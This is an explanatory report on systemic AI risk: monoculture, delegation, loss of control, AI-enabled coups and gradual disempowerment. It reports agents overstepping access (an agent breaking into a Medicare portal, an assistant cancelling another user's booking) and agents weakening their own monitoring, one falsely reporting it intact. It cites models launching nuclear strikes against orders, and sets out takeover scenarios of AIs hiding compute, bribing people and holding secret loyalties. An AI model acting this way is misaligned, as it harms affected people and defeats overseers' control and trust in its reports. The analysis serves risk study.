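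A correlation of −0.22 is modest, and only four of the ten benchmarks had individual estimates clearly below zero. Tieman and Markou also didn't test whether a group of models chosen this way makes fewer joint errors than one chosen at random. A buyer would have to repeat the measurements after every update, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends. Models can also become less independent over time. In small pools of six to ten models, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) found in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* that training the models on outputs from a common teacher made them easier to compromise together.

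Developers could try to make their models differ, so that they don't all fail on the same cases. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows mathematically when this is possible. If a model fails on some case because of random choices made during training, retraining it with new ones may give a model that succeeds. If it fails because the data contain nothing about that case, retraining on the same data generally won't help. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a rare condition, and several hospitals train models on the same 3,000 records. There is a 5% chance that none of those patients has the condition, and then every model may miss it. Doubling the records to 6,000 cuts that chance to 0.25%, but training another ten models on the original 3,000 leaves it at 5%.

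Using different models gives little protection if they all treat the same false report as true. Each would need an independent way to check it, such as a different data source or a person who can phone the company. Ross and colleagues didn't test a market with several families of models, so some families might have been less likely than others to accept a false report.

Variety can also lead to more mistakes. Suppose the most popular model is also the best and is wrong 2% of the time, while a usefully different one is wrong 3% of the time. A hospital that chooses the different one makes more mistakes with its own patients, but the benefit goes largely to other hospitals, which can send their patients there on the day the popular model fails. Each hospital will therefore tend to pick the popular model, much as each firm in Kleinberg and Raghavan's market picks the shared algorithm. A backup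 that uses no AI, such as staff who can work from paper records, probably shares fewer causes of failure with a language model than another language model does, but it works only as long as the hospital employs people who know how to do the job.

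## Handing decisions and access to AI systems

Delegation means giving an AI system a decision or task together with the access needed to carry it out. The same model can be harmless or dangerous depending on what is delegated to it. For example, a hospital's model might misplace a decimal point once in 100,000 prescriptions. If it only suggests doses to a pharmacist who notices nine out of ten such mistakes, one prescription in a million ends in a wrong dose. If it sets the infusion pumps itself, the rate is ten times higher. If it can change every pump in the building with one command, a single mistake could harm every patient on a pump at once. Delegation also makes the hospital more dependent on the AI. A hospital that loses its AI for a day will cope well if the AI only drafted letters, but badly if it also ordered drugs and set the doses.

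### Context, affordances and permissions

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research use this idea in a framework for preventing loss of control over AI. They wanted to start from capabilities and propensities, but found no agreement on which ones an AI needs to escape human control, or at what level. So they focused on three things outside the model that people can change today.

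An AI's deployment context is the job it does and where it does it. An AI that transcribes archive documents for an army is much less risky than one that helps the same army choose targets. Affordances are the AI's means of affecting the world, such as an internet connection or an email account. Permissions are what people authorise it to do with those means. An AI with access to a social media site might have permission to read posts but not to publish them.

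A context is high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe damage and the setting is so complex and fast-moving that a fault could spread before anyone responded. Stix and colleagues give critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as examples.

Stix and colleagues found 40 scenarios of lost control in 130 works, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They call an incident a deviation if it costs less than about $1.4 billion, a threshold they adapted from an American assessment of national risks. More damaging incidents are either bounded loss of control, which people can contain at great cost, or strict loss of control, which people can't contain, such as human extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict. A $2 billion loss would count as bounded but falls well short of mass death, so only the upper part of the bounded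 range is catastrophic. Stix and colleagues left out the slow transfer of power from people to AI because its outcome is so uncertain.

### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues argue that society will probably reach what they call a state of vulnerability. In this state, an AI has, or could get for itself, enough capability, resources and access to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong.

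A malfunction would trigger the catastrophe. Some malfunctions are misalignment, in which the AI's goals differ from what people intended. Stix and colleagues call the rest pure malfunctions, and their example is a fault in GPT-2 and GPT-3. When a user asked what the string "SolidGoldMagikarp" referred to, the model explained the word "distribute". Even if researchers solved misalignment completely, faults like this could remain.

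Their argument that all this ends in a loss of control has four premises:

1. AI keeps getting more capable.
2. AI gets broader access in higher-stakes settings.
3. A malfunction eventually happens while an AI has that access.
4. The malfunction leads to a loss of control.

Existing trends support the first premise well. But Stix and colleagues can't say how much capability is enough, and they noted in 2025 that experts seemed to agree that AI did not yet have it. Without a stated capability level and date, the general argument isn't an expected-capability threat model, even on the looser definition. A narrower version can qualify. For example, an AI that operators connect to a power grid might send a disastrous command using only abilities they had already tested.

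The second premise is mainly about what people will choose to do. Stix and colleagues expect people to widen an AI's access because they misjudge it, want to get more use out of it, or see competitors doing the same. Companies already let agents edit their code and use the internet, so the premise seems likely to hold for office work. It is less certain for nuclear power stations, whose operators have accepted slow procedures for decades for safety.

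The third premise depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance of a serious malfunction stays at 2% a year, the chance of at least one reaches 64% after 50 years and keeps rising towards certainty. If engineers instead halve the risk every year, starting from 2%, the total chance never reaches 4%. The word "eventually" is therefore justified only if the risk stops falling at some point. Stix and colleagues give a reason to think it might, since every new model, task or permission changes the risk, and earlier reductions may not carry over.

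The fourth premise is the weakest, because most malfunctions, such as confusing two words, do little harm. Stix and colleagues largely build this premise into their definition, since a society is in a state of vulnerability only if a malfunction would be enough to cause a disaster. That makes the fourth premise safer but the state harder to reach, so the argument depends more on the second premise. They also argue that we should assume a malfunction will happen because nobody can prove in advance that it won't. This is a sensible rule for designing safeguards, but it isn't evidence about how likely the disaster is, which they don't estimate.

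They make a good case that some AI will sooner or later malfunction while it has access to something important. They give much less reason to expect a catastrophe to follow, and they think layers of testing, monitoring and emergency planning could prevent one.

### More access than the task needs

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that OpenAI's researchers had asked it to look into public spending on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents tabled in parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then turned to the Medicare portal, where it found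 a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of some program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

The context was ordinary research and the affordance was an internet connection. Nobody had given the agent permission to enter the portal, and OpenAI accepts in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models used government websites in ways "they were not authorised to". The agent found and exploited a weakness in a computer system, an ability that security tests had already measured in other models. In Stix and colleagues' terms the breach was a deviation, but it was also a small example of an AI getting access for itself.

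A rule about what an agent may do does not stop an agent that breaks it, so something the agent can't alter has to enforce the rule. An AI research assistant needs to read public pages but seldom needs to send commands to a server, so a filter that allowed only reading might well have prevented the breach.

The Australian Signals Directorate, which handles the country's cyber security, describes a more everyday case from August (ASD 2026). An AI assistant changed a gym's booking system so that it could reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval, and couldn't undo the removal. An assistant given access to make one person's booking should not be able to cancel someone else's. The harm here was trivial, but the fault would be the same in a system that allocated hospital beds.

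### Decisions faster than people can review

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and a person needs three minutes to check one. A single reviewer can then check 20 actions an hour, or 2% of them. If the agent keeps repeating a mistake, the reviewer will find it after about 50 repetitions on average, which may be acceptable for small refunds. But if the agent makes a single irreversible mistake, the reviewer has only a 2% chance of catching it in time.

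The company could hire 50 reviewers, but it would lose much of the savings it hoped for. It would do better to sort the actions first. If only 20 of the 1,000 are irreversible, the company can require one person's approval for those and leave the rest to the agent. This works as long as the company knows which actions are irreversible. As the gym example shows, that isn't always obvious.

The Medicare breach shows how late a review can find an incident when there is too much to check. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a retrospective review of what the company called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI told the Australian government 29 days later, by emailing an inbox for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the following afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Ax Sharma of Manifold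 Security, quoted by Coker, concluded that other organisations should also assume they can't see what their agents are doing unless they monitor the agents while they run.

### Supervisors who stop checking

Having enough reviewers doesn't guarantee a review. If an AI makes a mistake with probability p and its supervisor catches a share v of the mistakes, the rate that gets through is

p × (1 − v).

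If an AI makes mistakes in 1% of its decisions and a supervisor catches 90% of those mistakes, one mistake gets through per 1,000 decisions. Suppose a new model makes mistakes in only 0.1% of its decisions, and the supervisor starts approving everything because they almost never find a mistake. One mistake still gets through per 1,000 decisions. If the company then gives the new model ten times as much work because it is more reliable, ten times as many mistakes get through.

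Psychologists use the term automation bias for this tendency to defer to a machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%. The radiologists knew they were in a study, and the suggestions were wrong more often than a good AI's would be. They might defer even more in daily work, with fewer mistakes to keep them alert.

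Supervisors can also be misled if they trust an agent's account of its own work. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had weakened the system that monitors them for misbehaviour. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to preserve the monitoring, but treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it. One of them falsely told its user that it had left the monitoring in place. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent continues a task when it should stop, but said it had no satisfying explanation. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), the company did not rank these among its most severe incidents.

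The agents were doing internal coding tasks and had access to part of the monitoring as well as the code they had to work on. They needed no skill beyond the ordinary programming that OpenAI had assigned them. These two incidents are therefore a clearer example of danger without any new capability than the Medicare breach, although nobody reported any harm from them. They also suggest keeping a monitor where the agents it watches can't change it.

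### Skills that fade

A supervisor who notices a fault still has to be able to take over. The best-known evidence that AI can erode this ability comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to point out possible growths in the bowel. Doctors then used the AI in some examinations but not in others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

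Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one adenoma in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but something other than lost skill might. The study was observational, so the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed. In the later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, less than they had found without it a few months earlier, which suggests that something else had changed. The study also covered just 19 doctors, all highly experienced, and three months is too short to show whether a loss of skill would last or whether a few weeks without the AI would restore it.

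Even taken at face value, a fall of about a fifth in detection leaves doctors who can still do the job. People who never learn the job are a greater worry. If a control room runs on AI for 20 years, the engineers who once ran it by hand will retire, and their replacements will have had little practice because the AI rarely failed. Airlines face a similar problem with autopilots and make pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators. Hospitals and grid operators could train their staff the same way, at some expense. They would need that training most if their AI agents all ran on the same model and failed on the same day.

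### When a team of agents shares the job

An agent's immediate supervisor may be another agent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of a company in which one agent processes new employees while others set up their computer access and pay. They warn that people may lose track of what the agents pass to one another, and that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group.

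In Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis experiment, programs written by single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than programs written by teams of agents, across the five models tested. To find out why, the researchers had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, whether any had noticed patients coming to harm, and whether any had tried to fix the problem. When the researchers compared runs that were alike in these three respects, the gap shrank to 4 points.

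They call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a crowd fail to help. Each agent kept to its own part of the program, which is normally what its users want, and none took responsibility for the whole. The explanation is plausible but not proven, since runs in which agents tested the program may have differed in other ways. It also fitted a second task less well, in which the agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. In that task, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

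The researchers then tried various ways of organising the team. The table shows how many more sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team, averaged over the models.

| Arrangement | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 |
| Team with one agent in charge of safety | 26 |
| Team with both the specification and the safety lead | 32 |

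The gain from the group chat was small enough to be chance. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible did not reliably help either. Combining the specification with a safety lead also worked best on the news task, although with one model the team remained 8 points behind the single agent. All five models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may behave differently.

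These results complicate the advice to give each agent as little access as possible. The ordinary team's programmers stayed within narrow assignments, and no one's assignment covered the danger. The safety lead helped because it had authority to change any file in the project, but that authority also means a malfunction in the safety lead could do the most damage.

### Military and nuclear decisions

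A single mistaken decision about nuclear weapons could kill millions of people, whereas most delegated decisions can each do only limited harm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American strategy to link sensors and forces across the armed services and use AI to organise the incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to bring nuclear command, control and communications into the same system.

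An AI with no authority over nuclear weapons can still influence a launch, because it affects what the person in charge believes. Suppose the chance that a real attack begins on a given day is one in a million, and a warning system raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Even if the system never misses an attack, about 99% of its alarms are false. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had to judge a report of five incoming American missiles. He correctly treated it as a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles. An officer who gets only an AI's summary and has a few minutes to act may not see a detail like that.

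Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models made decisions as the leaders of nations in a simulated world. All five tended to escalate conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. Xu and colleagues later tested 12 newer models and found that some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Even those models are now old, and a model may behave differently in a real command post than in a text simulation. The results are still a reason for caution, because the failures came from the models' propensities, and choosing a nuclear strike required no exceptional strategic skill.

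Stix and colleagues think some uses of AI are too dangerous whatever their benefits and safeguards, and give direct control of nuclear weapons as their example. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi likewise affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, 2026). No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. China's account, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

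Bessent's version covers many more decisions than the 2024 statement, but the word "involved" is weak, since it includes an officer who has 30 seconds to confirm a machine's recommendation. Such a promise is also hard to check, because no instrument can show one country whether the other's officers are really making the decisions. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under an earlier missile treaty, by contrast, could measure the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned type or a permitted one that looked identical.

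### Limiting what an AI may touch

Operators can choose what to connect an AI system to, such as a power station, even though developers can't fully control which abilities emerge from training. Stix and colleagues recommend the principle of least privilege, a long-standing rule in computer security that a program should have only the access its task requires. For each form of access, the operator asks whether the task needs it and what else the AI could do with it, then sets permissions to block whatever the task doesn't need. Guidance that ASD (2026) published in July adds explicit limits on what an agent may plan and do by itself, records of its actions, and a way to halt it.

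Least privilege protects against both misalignment and pure malfunctions, so operators don't need to know in advance which they will face. It also gives some protection against unforeseen abilities, since an AI can't use a new skill on a system it can't reach. Its main weakness is that an AI may get past the barriers. The Medicare agent got past one, and models that can take over a simulated company network would get past many more.

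Limiting an AI's access also makes it less useful. Suppose wide access would save a company $10 million a year but add a 1% annual chance of a disaster costing $5 billion. The expected cost to society is $50 million a year, so the company should keep access narrow. But if the company is worth only $500 million, that is the most it can lose, and its own expected cost is $5 million a year. It therefore gains by widening access, and a more careful rival loses business to it. Stix and colleagues expect this kind of pressure to grow as AI becomes more useful, until companies find it hard to keep limits they once accepted easily.

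Governments can change the company's incentives by making it insure against the whole loss or by banning some connections. Australia's prime minister ordered an urgent review after the Medicare breach, and the government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Limits are harder to impose on rival armed forces, because no insurer or court has power over them and each may fear that the other will decide faster.

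## AI labour replacing the people whose cooperation limits power

Armies, companies and governments that use AI may come to need fewer people. This could weaken a limit on their power, because people who do necessary work can refuse to do it. A president who orders an illegal crackdown needs thousands of police officers to carry it out, and a company that wants to hide a crime needs its accountants to keep quiet.

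Three well-known arguments start from the premise that rulers, firms and would-be usurpers have always needed many other people's work and consent, and that AI labour could remove this need. In the population argument, power passes to the AI systems themselves because there are so many of them. In the coup argument, it passes to a few people who command AI instead of soldiers and officials. In the gradual disempowerment argument, people slowly lose power, without anyone seizing it, as the economy and the state stop depending on them.

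A plot that needs fewer people could be much more likely to stay secret. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 helpers, and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is about one in 23,000. If AI does the work of 990 of them, leaving ten people, the chance rises to about 90%. Real people don't decide independently, though. Soldiers, for example, often wait to see which side is winning, so a plot may get help from nearly everyone or nearly nobody. The calculation also assumes that the AI never refuses, which depends on how its developers trained it.

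### Replacing a freelancer

All three arguments depend on how much human work AI can do. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often judges consider the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

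A score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI could replace 41.3% of freelancers. A freelancer who completed only two projects in five would soon lose their clients, so a company that uses AI instead has to know in advance which projects will succeed or pay someone to check them all. Freelance projects also tend to have a clear brief and endpoint, while a tax inspector or an army officer has to deal with whatever comes up. And the index covers only remote work.

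Still, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) grew about 27-fold in roughly 13 months. If they grew by the same factor again, the score would reach about 95% by the end of 2027. But two scores are far too few to establish a trend, and the projects that AI still fails may be the hardest ones.

AI has already begun to replace some human help at work. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* describes a survey of 1,106 employed American adults in which one in five said AI now did work they had once given to a coworker or contractor. These were tasks rather than whole jobs, but people who can give a task to AI no longer need a colleague to agree to do it.

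### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky set out the population argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He argues that AIs with roughly human abilities would be dangerous enough, because they could outnumber people and control more resources. Earlier writers had mostly imagined a superintelligence that could invent irresistible weapons or manipulate anyone.

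The calculation adapts figures from an earlier report by Ajeya Cotra. Karnofsky assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036 as a single system that can do anything a person can do from a computer. Training it takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. With the same amount of computation that went into training, its owner could therefore run copies for a total of

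10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years. If the training took a year, the same computers could then run about 300 million copies at once. That is over 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. If the training took only 100 days, the developer must have had more computers, and they could run over a billion copies.

The figure of 300 million is so large because training takes far more computation than running a copy. If training took 10²⁶ operations and running a copy still took 10¹⁴ a second, the computation used for training would run copies for a total of only about 32,000 years. But Karnofsky treats 300 million as only a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more computers and research how to run more copies on each one.

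### Counting agents on real chips

Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million agents running at once on leading models. The estimate starts from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory because that memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make (Li and Bye, 2026, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*). If the agents ran on cheap models instead, the upper bound would be nearly two billion (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

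Nine years before Karnofsky's assumed date, then, the world may have enough chips for between a tenth and a little over half of the 300 million copies. But Karnofsky's figure is for a single developer, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. A company with a tenth of the worldwide capacity Epoch AI estimates could run about 3 million to 17 million agents.

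These agents are also not human-level workers. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, shows how hard it is to convert computing power into an equivalent number of people. It estimates that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours, or about 240,000 tokens a day, that output would equal the work of 80 million people. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used 100,000 to a million tokens on work that takes a person an hour, which gives only 2.4 million to 24 million people. Epoch AI combines the two approaches into an estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do.

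AI inference capacity rose 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power alone, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. At that pace, inference capacity would grow tenfold in about 18 months, though Epoch AI expects growth to slow.

Karnofsky's critics can still object that the chips will be busy. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. If customers use every chip, no developer will have 100 million idle copies to assign to a new project. This makes the sudden appearance of an AI army less plausible, but there would be just as many AIs, and those already at work may have access to a company's accounts or a power station's controls.

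So many workers would also be hard to use well. Someone has to divide a project into parts, give each part to an agent and fit the results together. Epoch AI suggests that this could limit research even with millions of virtual researchers. In experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, teams of agents neglected safety checks that a single agent made, which also suggests that coordination is difficult. However, a small population could matter a great deal in the right job. *Counting AGIs* estimates that between thousands and tens of thousands of human researchers have driven recent progress in AI. A million capable AI researchers would be a tiny addition to the world's workforce but vastly outnumber the people now in that field.

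### Why would the copies turn on people?

A large population of AIs is no more dangerous in itself than a large population of people. Karnofsky acknowledges that his argument leaves out why AIs would attack. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and then asks who would win. So someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that AIs would ever turn on people in this way should give the whole scenario a probability below 1%, however many copies the chips can run.

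The assumption is less strange for copies of one model than for people. A conspiracy of 300 million people is absurd because each would need a reason to join and any of them could reveal it. Copies have the same weights, so a harmful propensity in one is probably present in the others. But they would also need to coordinate secretly for months while doing their ordinary work. That is much harder than behaving alike without any plan, as the agents did when they crowded onto one road in Ezaki and colleagues' experiment.

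Many companies and governments will have their own AI, but Karnofsky argues that these systems won't keep each other in check if AIs everywhere are willing to coordinate against people. The total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans would then decide the outcome. He is right, but his argument again assumes that this willingness is widespread. If only one company's models turned hostile, the others could help to stop them, and a balance of power would be a real protection.

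People could also switch off the servers. Karnofsky thinks the AIs would first find somewhere safe to run. They might bribe or threaten people into renting computers for them, or make a company's servers appear to be doing their assigned work. He thinks a modest amount of property could then run a huge number of AIs. On 2025 hardware, this seems to underestimate how hard they would be to hide. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers assumed that OpenAI had about 480,000 chips' worth of capacity for running models, so a million workers would need roughly 70,000 chips. A secret building with that many chips would use as much electricity as a large town. Better chips will shrink the building, but for now the AIs could hide far more easily inside a company's own data centre. Monitoring that the models can't alter would make that harder.

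Karnofsky expects warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time. He bases this doubt on a comparison with civil wars, in which rebels often avoid hopeless early attacks and then move together when they see a chance. The comparison is reasonable, though AI models, unlike rebels, can be paused and inspected.

The population argument depends on several abilities, some much better supported by evidence than others. In tests, models have taken over an undefended company network and done some freelance work to a professional standard. That they will do nearly all remote work at that standard is at best a prediction, and supporting it would take a better trend than two scores on the Remote Labor Index. Karnofsky's date of 2036 is based mainly on assumptions about how much computation human-level AI needs, not on a trend in what AI can do. Long secret coordination and building an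 army are even further from anything models have done in tests. So although the argument needs no superhuman ability, it doesn't yet meet the strict definition of an expected-capability threat model.

### Coups without soldiers

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Members of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Civil servants and workers can also refuse. In March 1920 the leaders of the Kapp Putsch occupied Berlin's government buildings, but most senior officials wouldn't follow their orders and workers went on strike. Wolfgang Kapp gave up after four days.

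In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power without the people whose cooperation they would otherwise need, including in an established democracy. Davidson, of the research institute Forethought, discusses the paper in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

The simplest route is for political or military leaders to replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The leaders of an AI company could instead build a secret loyalty into its models. Military robots that ran on those models might pass every security test and carry out a coup once an army had bought them. Finally, a few insiders might have sole access to superhuman abilities in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use them to build up power until they could stage a coup.

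The insiders' superhuman abilities mostly go beyond what tests have shown, so that route generally needs a new capability. Replacing staff requires only that AI match the people it replaces. The plotters need to replace only those whose refusal could stop them, such as the soldiers and police who would use force, the intelligence officers who might discover the plot, and the officials who pass on orders and pay wages. Fully automating an army's payroll, for example, would still leave it dependent on soldiers who are willing to shoot.

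Some of these jobs are mostly office work, for which the Remote Labor Index is a rough gauge. An AI that completes 41% of freelance projects can do part of a ministry's work but can't run the ministry. Other jobs involve the use of force. Armed drones can already kill people, but controlling a hostile capital for weeks would take large numbers of machines that can patrol streets, guard buildings and arrest people. Scores on remote work can't be used to predict when robots will be able to do this. The coup argument is therefore strictly an expected-capability threat model only for plots in which AI does the office work and enough human soldiers remain loyal. For plots without those soldiers, the argument needs a trend in robotics that can be used to estimate when machines could replace them.

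A secret loyalty is mainly a matter of propensity. Betley and colleagues unintentionally changed GPT-4o's behaviour across many subjects with just 6,000 examples, so a developer trying to change a model's behaviour would presumably find it easier. But a useful secret loyalty is much harder to build than a general tendency to misbehave, because it has to stay hidden through testing and then work reliably on the day of the coup.

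### Soldiers that all refuse, or all obey

Replacing people with AI could also make the refusal of illegal orders more reliable. A human soldier may refuse to fire because the order is illegal, because it seems wrong, or because a relative is in the crowd, while an AI's response depends on its training and instructions. If its developers trained it to reject illegal orders and the training worked, every copy would refuse. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against helping with coups, audits for secret loyalties, and buying AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

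Suppose an army runs on copies of one model, which has a 1% chance of refusing an illegal order. The copies all refuse or all obey, so the order has a 99% chance of being carried out. If the army were instead 1,000 people who each independently had a 1% chance of refusing, they would almost certainly stop it. If the army needs models from five developers to act together, and each independently has a 50% chance of refusing, all five obey only one time in 32. Using several developers would help less if they trained their models in similar ways, or if one person could order all five to change their models.

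The best objection to the coup argument is that people could refuse to be replaced while they still have the power to refuse. A parliament can ban an army from running on AI loyal to one person, and officers who see their jobs disappearing have strong reason to support the ban. Defenders can reply that most of the replacement may happen before anyone plots a coup. Each step would save money or match a foreign rival, and a leader would notice only later that nobody left in the army could refuse orders. This seems plausible for intelligence analysis and logistics, but it is less plausible for a whole army, where the change would be slow and very visible.

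A usurper would also have to trust the AI. A comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a post on the website LessWrong about the paper, argues that anyone attempting such a coup would probably make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power, since the plotter can't easily use other people to control the AI at the same time. This risk may deter careful plotters, but it also means that the people most willing to try would be those who had thought least about the danger, and that a failed human coup could end with misaligned AI in power, the outcome Karnofsky fears.

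A successful coup isn't necessarily a catastrophe in the sense used here. Many dictatorships have ended when the army changed sides, officials stopped obeying or the dictator died. AI soldiers and officials would remove the first two causes if they stayed loyal, and they could go on obeying a chosen heir after the dictator's death. That makes a permanent dictatorship more likely than it used to be, though the regime could still be brought down by a lost war or a fault in its own AI.

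### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose power without any plot, even if every AI system does exactly what its user wants. In their account, economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. The more important reason is that all three can't run without people's work and thought, so they have to keep people alive, educated and reasonably willing to take part. If AI replaces that work, this dependence disappears and people's ability to steer gets weaker.

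Wages give people influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60% of American GDP has gone to labour for over a century and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Firms make coffee because people want it and have money, which they mostly earn by working for other firms. If AI does the work, less money goes to workers, and firms gain less by making what workers want. In the milder outcome, people stay rich in absolute terms, perhaps through shares or government payments, but make a shrinking share of economic decisions. In the worse outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

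States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Suppose taxes on wages pay for 80% of a government's budget. A general strike would quickly bankrupt it, so it has to take workers seriously. If taxes on wages paid for 10% and taxes on AI companies for 90%, the government could ignore the same strike for years. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which can buy the loyalty of elites and the army and depend less on their citizens' consent. AI could also strengthen surveillance and policing enough to stop protests before they grow.

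The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so a belief that destroyed its followers eventually died out. AI systems can now write, select and pass on text, which could let ideas spread without benefiting any person. The paper's example is Sydney, an emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models behave similarly. The harm was small, as the paper says, and people did most of the spreading. The example shows that a pattern of behaviour can persist in AI systems, but not that it can do so without human interest.

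These changes could reinforce one another. A company that profits by replacing workers can spend part of the profit on lobbying for laws that make replacement easier. Attempts to help may also create new problems. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can afford food again, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs their work or taxes. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry as a precedent, since it spent decades paying to influence both policy and attitudes. It is somewhat reassuring that many countries eventually restricted smoking against the industry's wishes. But the voters who demanded this also worked, paid taxes and staffed the state, so governments needed their cooperation.

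### What failure looks like

Both the population argument and gradual disempowerment draw partly on *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. It describes two ways society could lose control without a sudden leap by a superintelligence.

In the first half of the essay, AI makes people much better at achieving goals, but only those they can measure. It is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than actual crime, or to increase people's wealth on paper than their real control over resources. The measurements look good for a long time while people lose the ability to steer what happens. In the second half, training produces AI systems that seek influence because influence helps them do well. They behave usefully until a shock, such as a war or a natural disaster, makes many automated systems fail together, and people can't regain control.

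Karnofsky refers readers to Christiano's essay for the general kind of scenario in which people create a huge AI population and come to depend on it. Gradual disempowerment is closer to the essay's first half, but differs in an important way. Christiano worries that AI will pursue a poor substitute for what people want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if each AI correctly followed its instructions, because the incentives of firms and states would still push the whole society away from human interests. Better training of individual models would therefore address Christiano's worry more fully than theirs.

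### Why competition drives it

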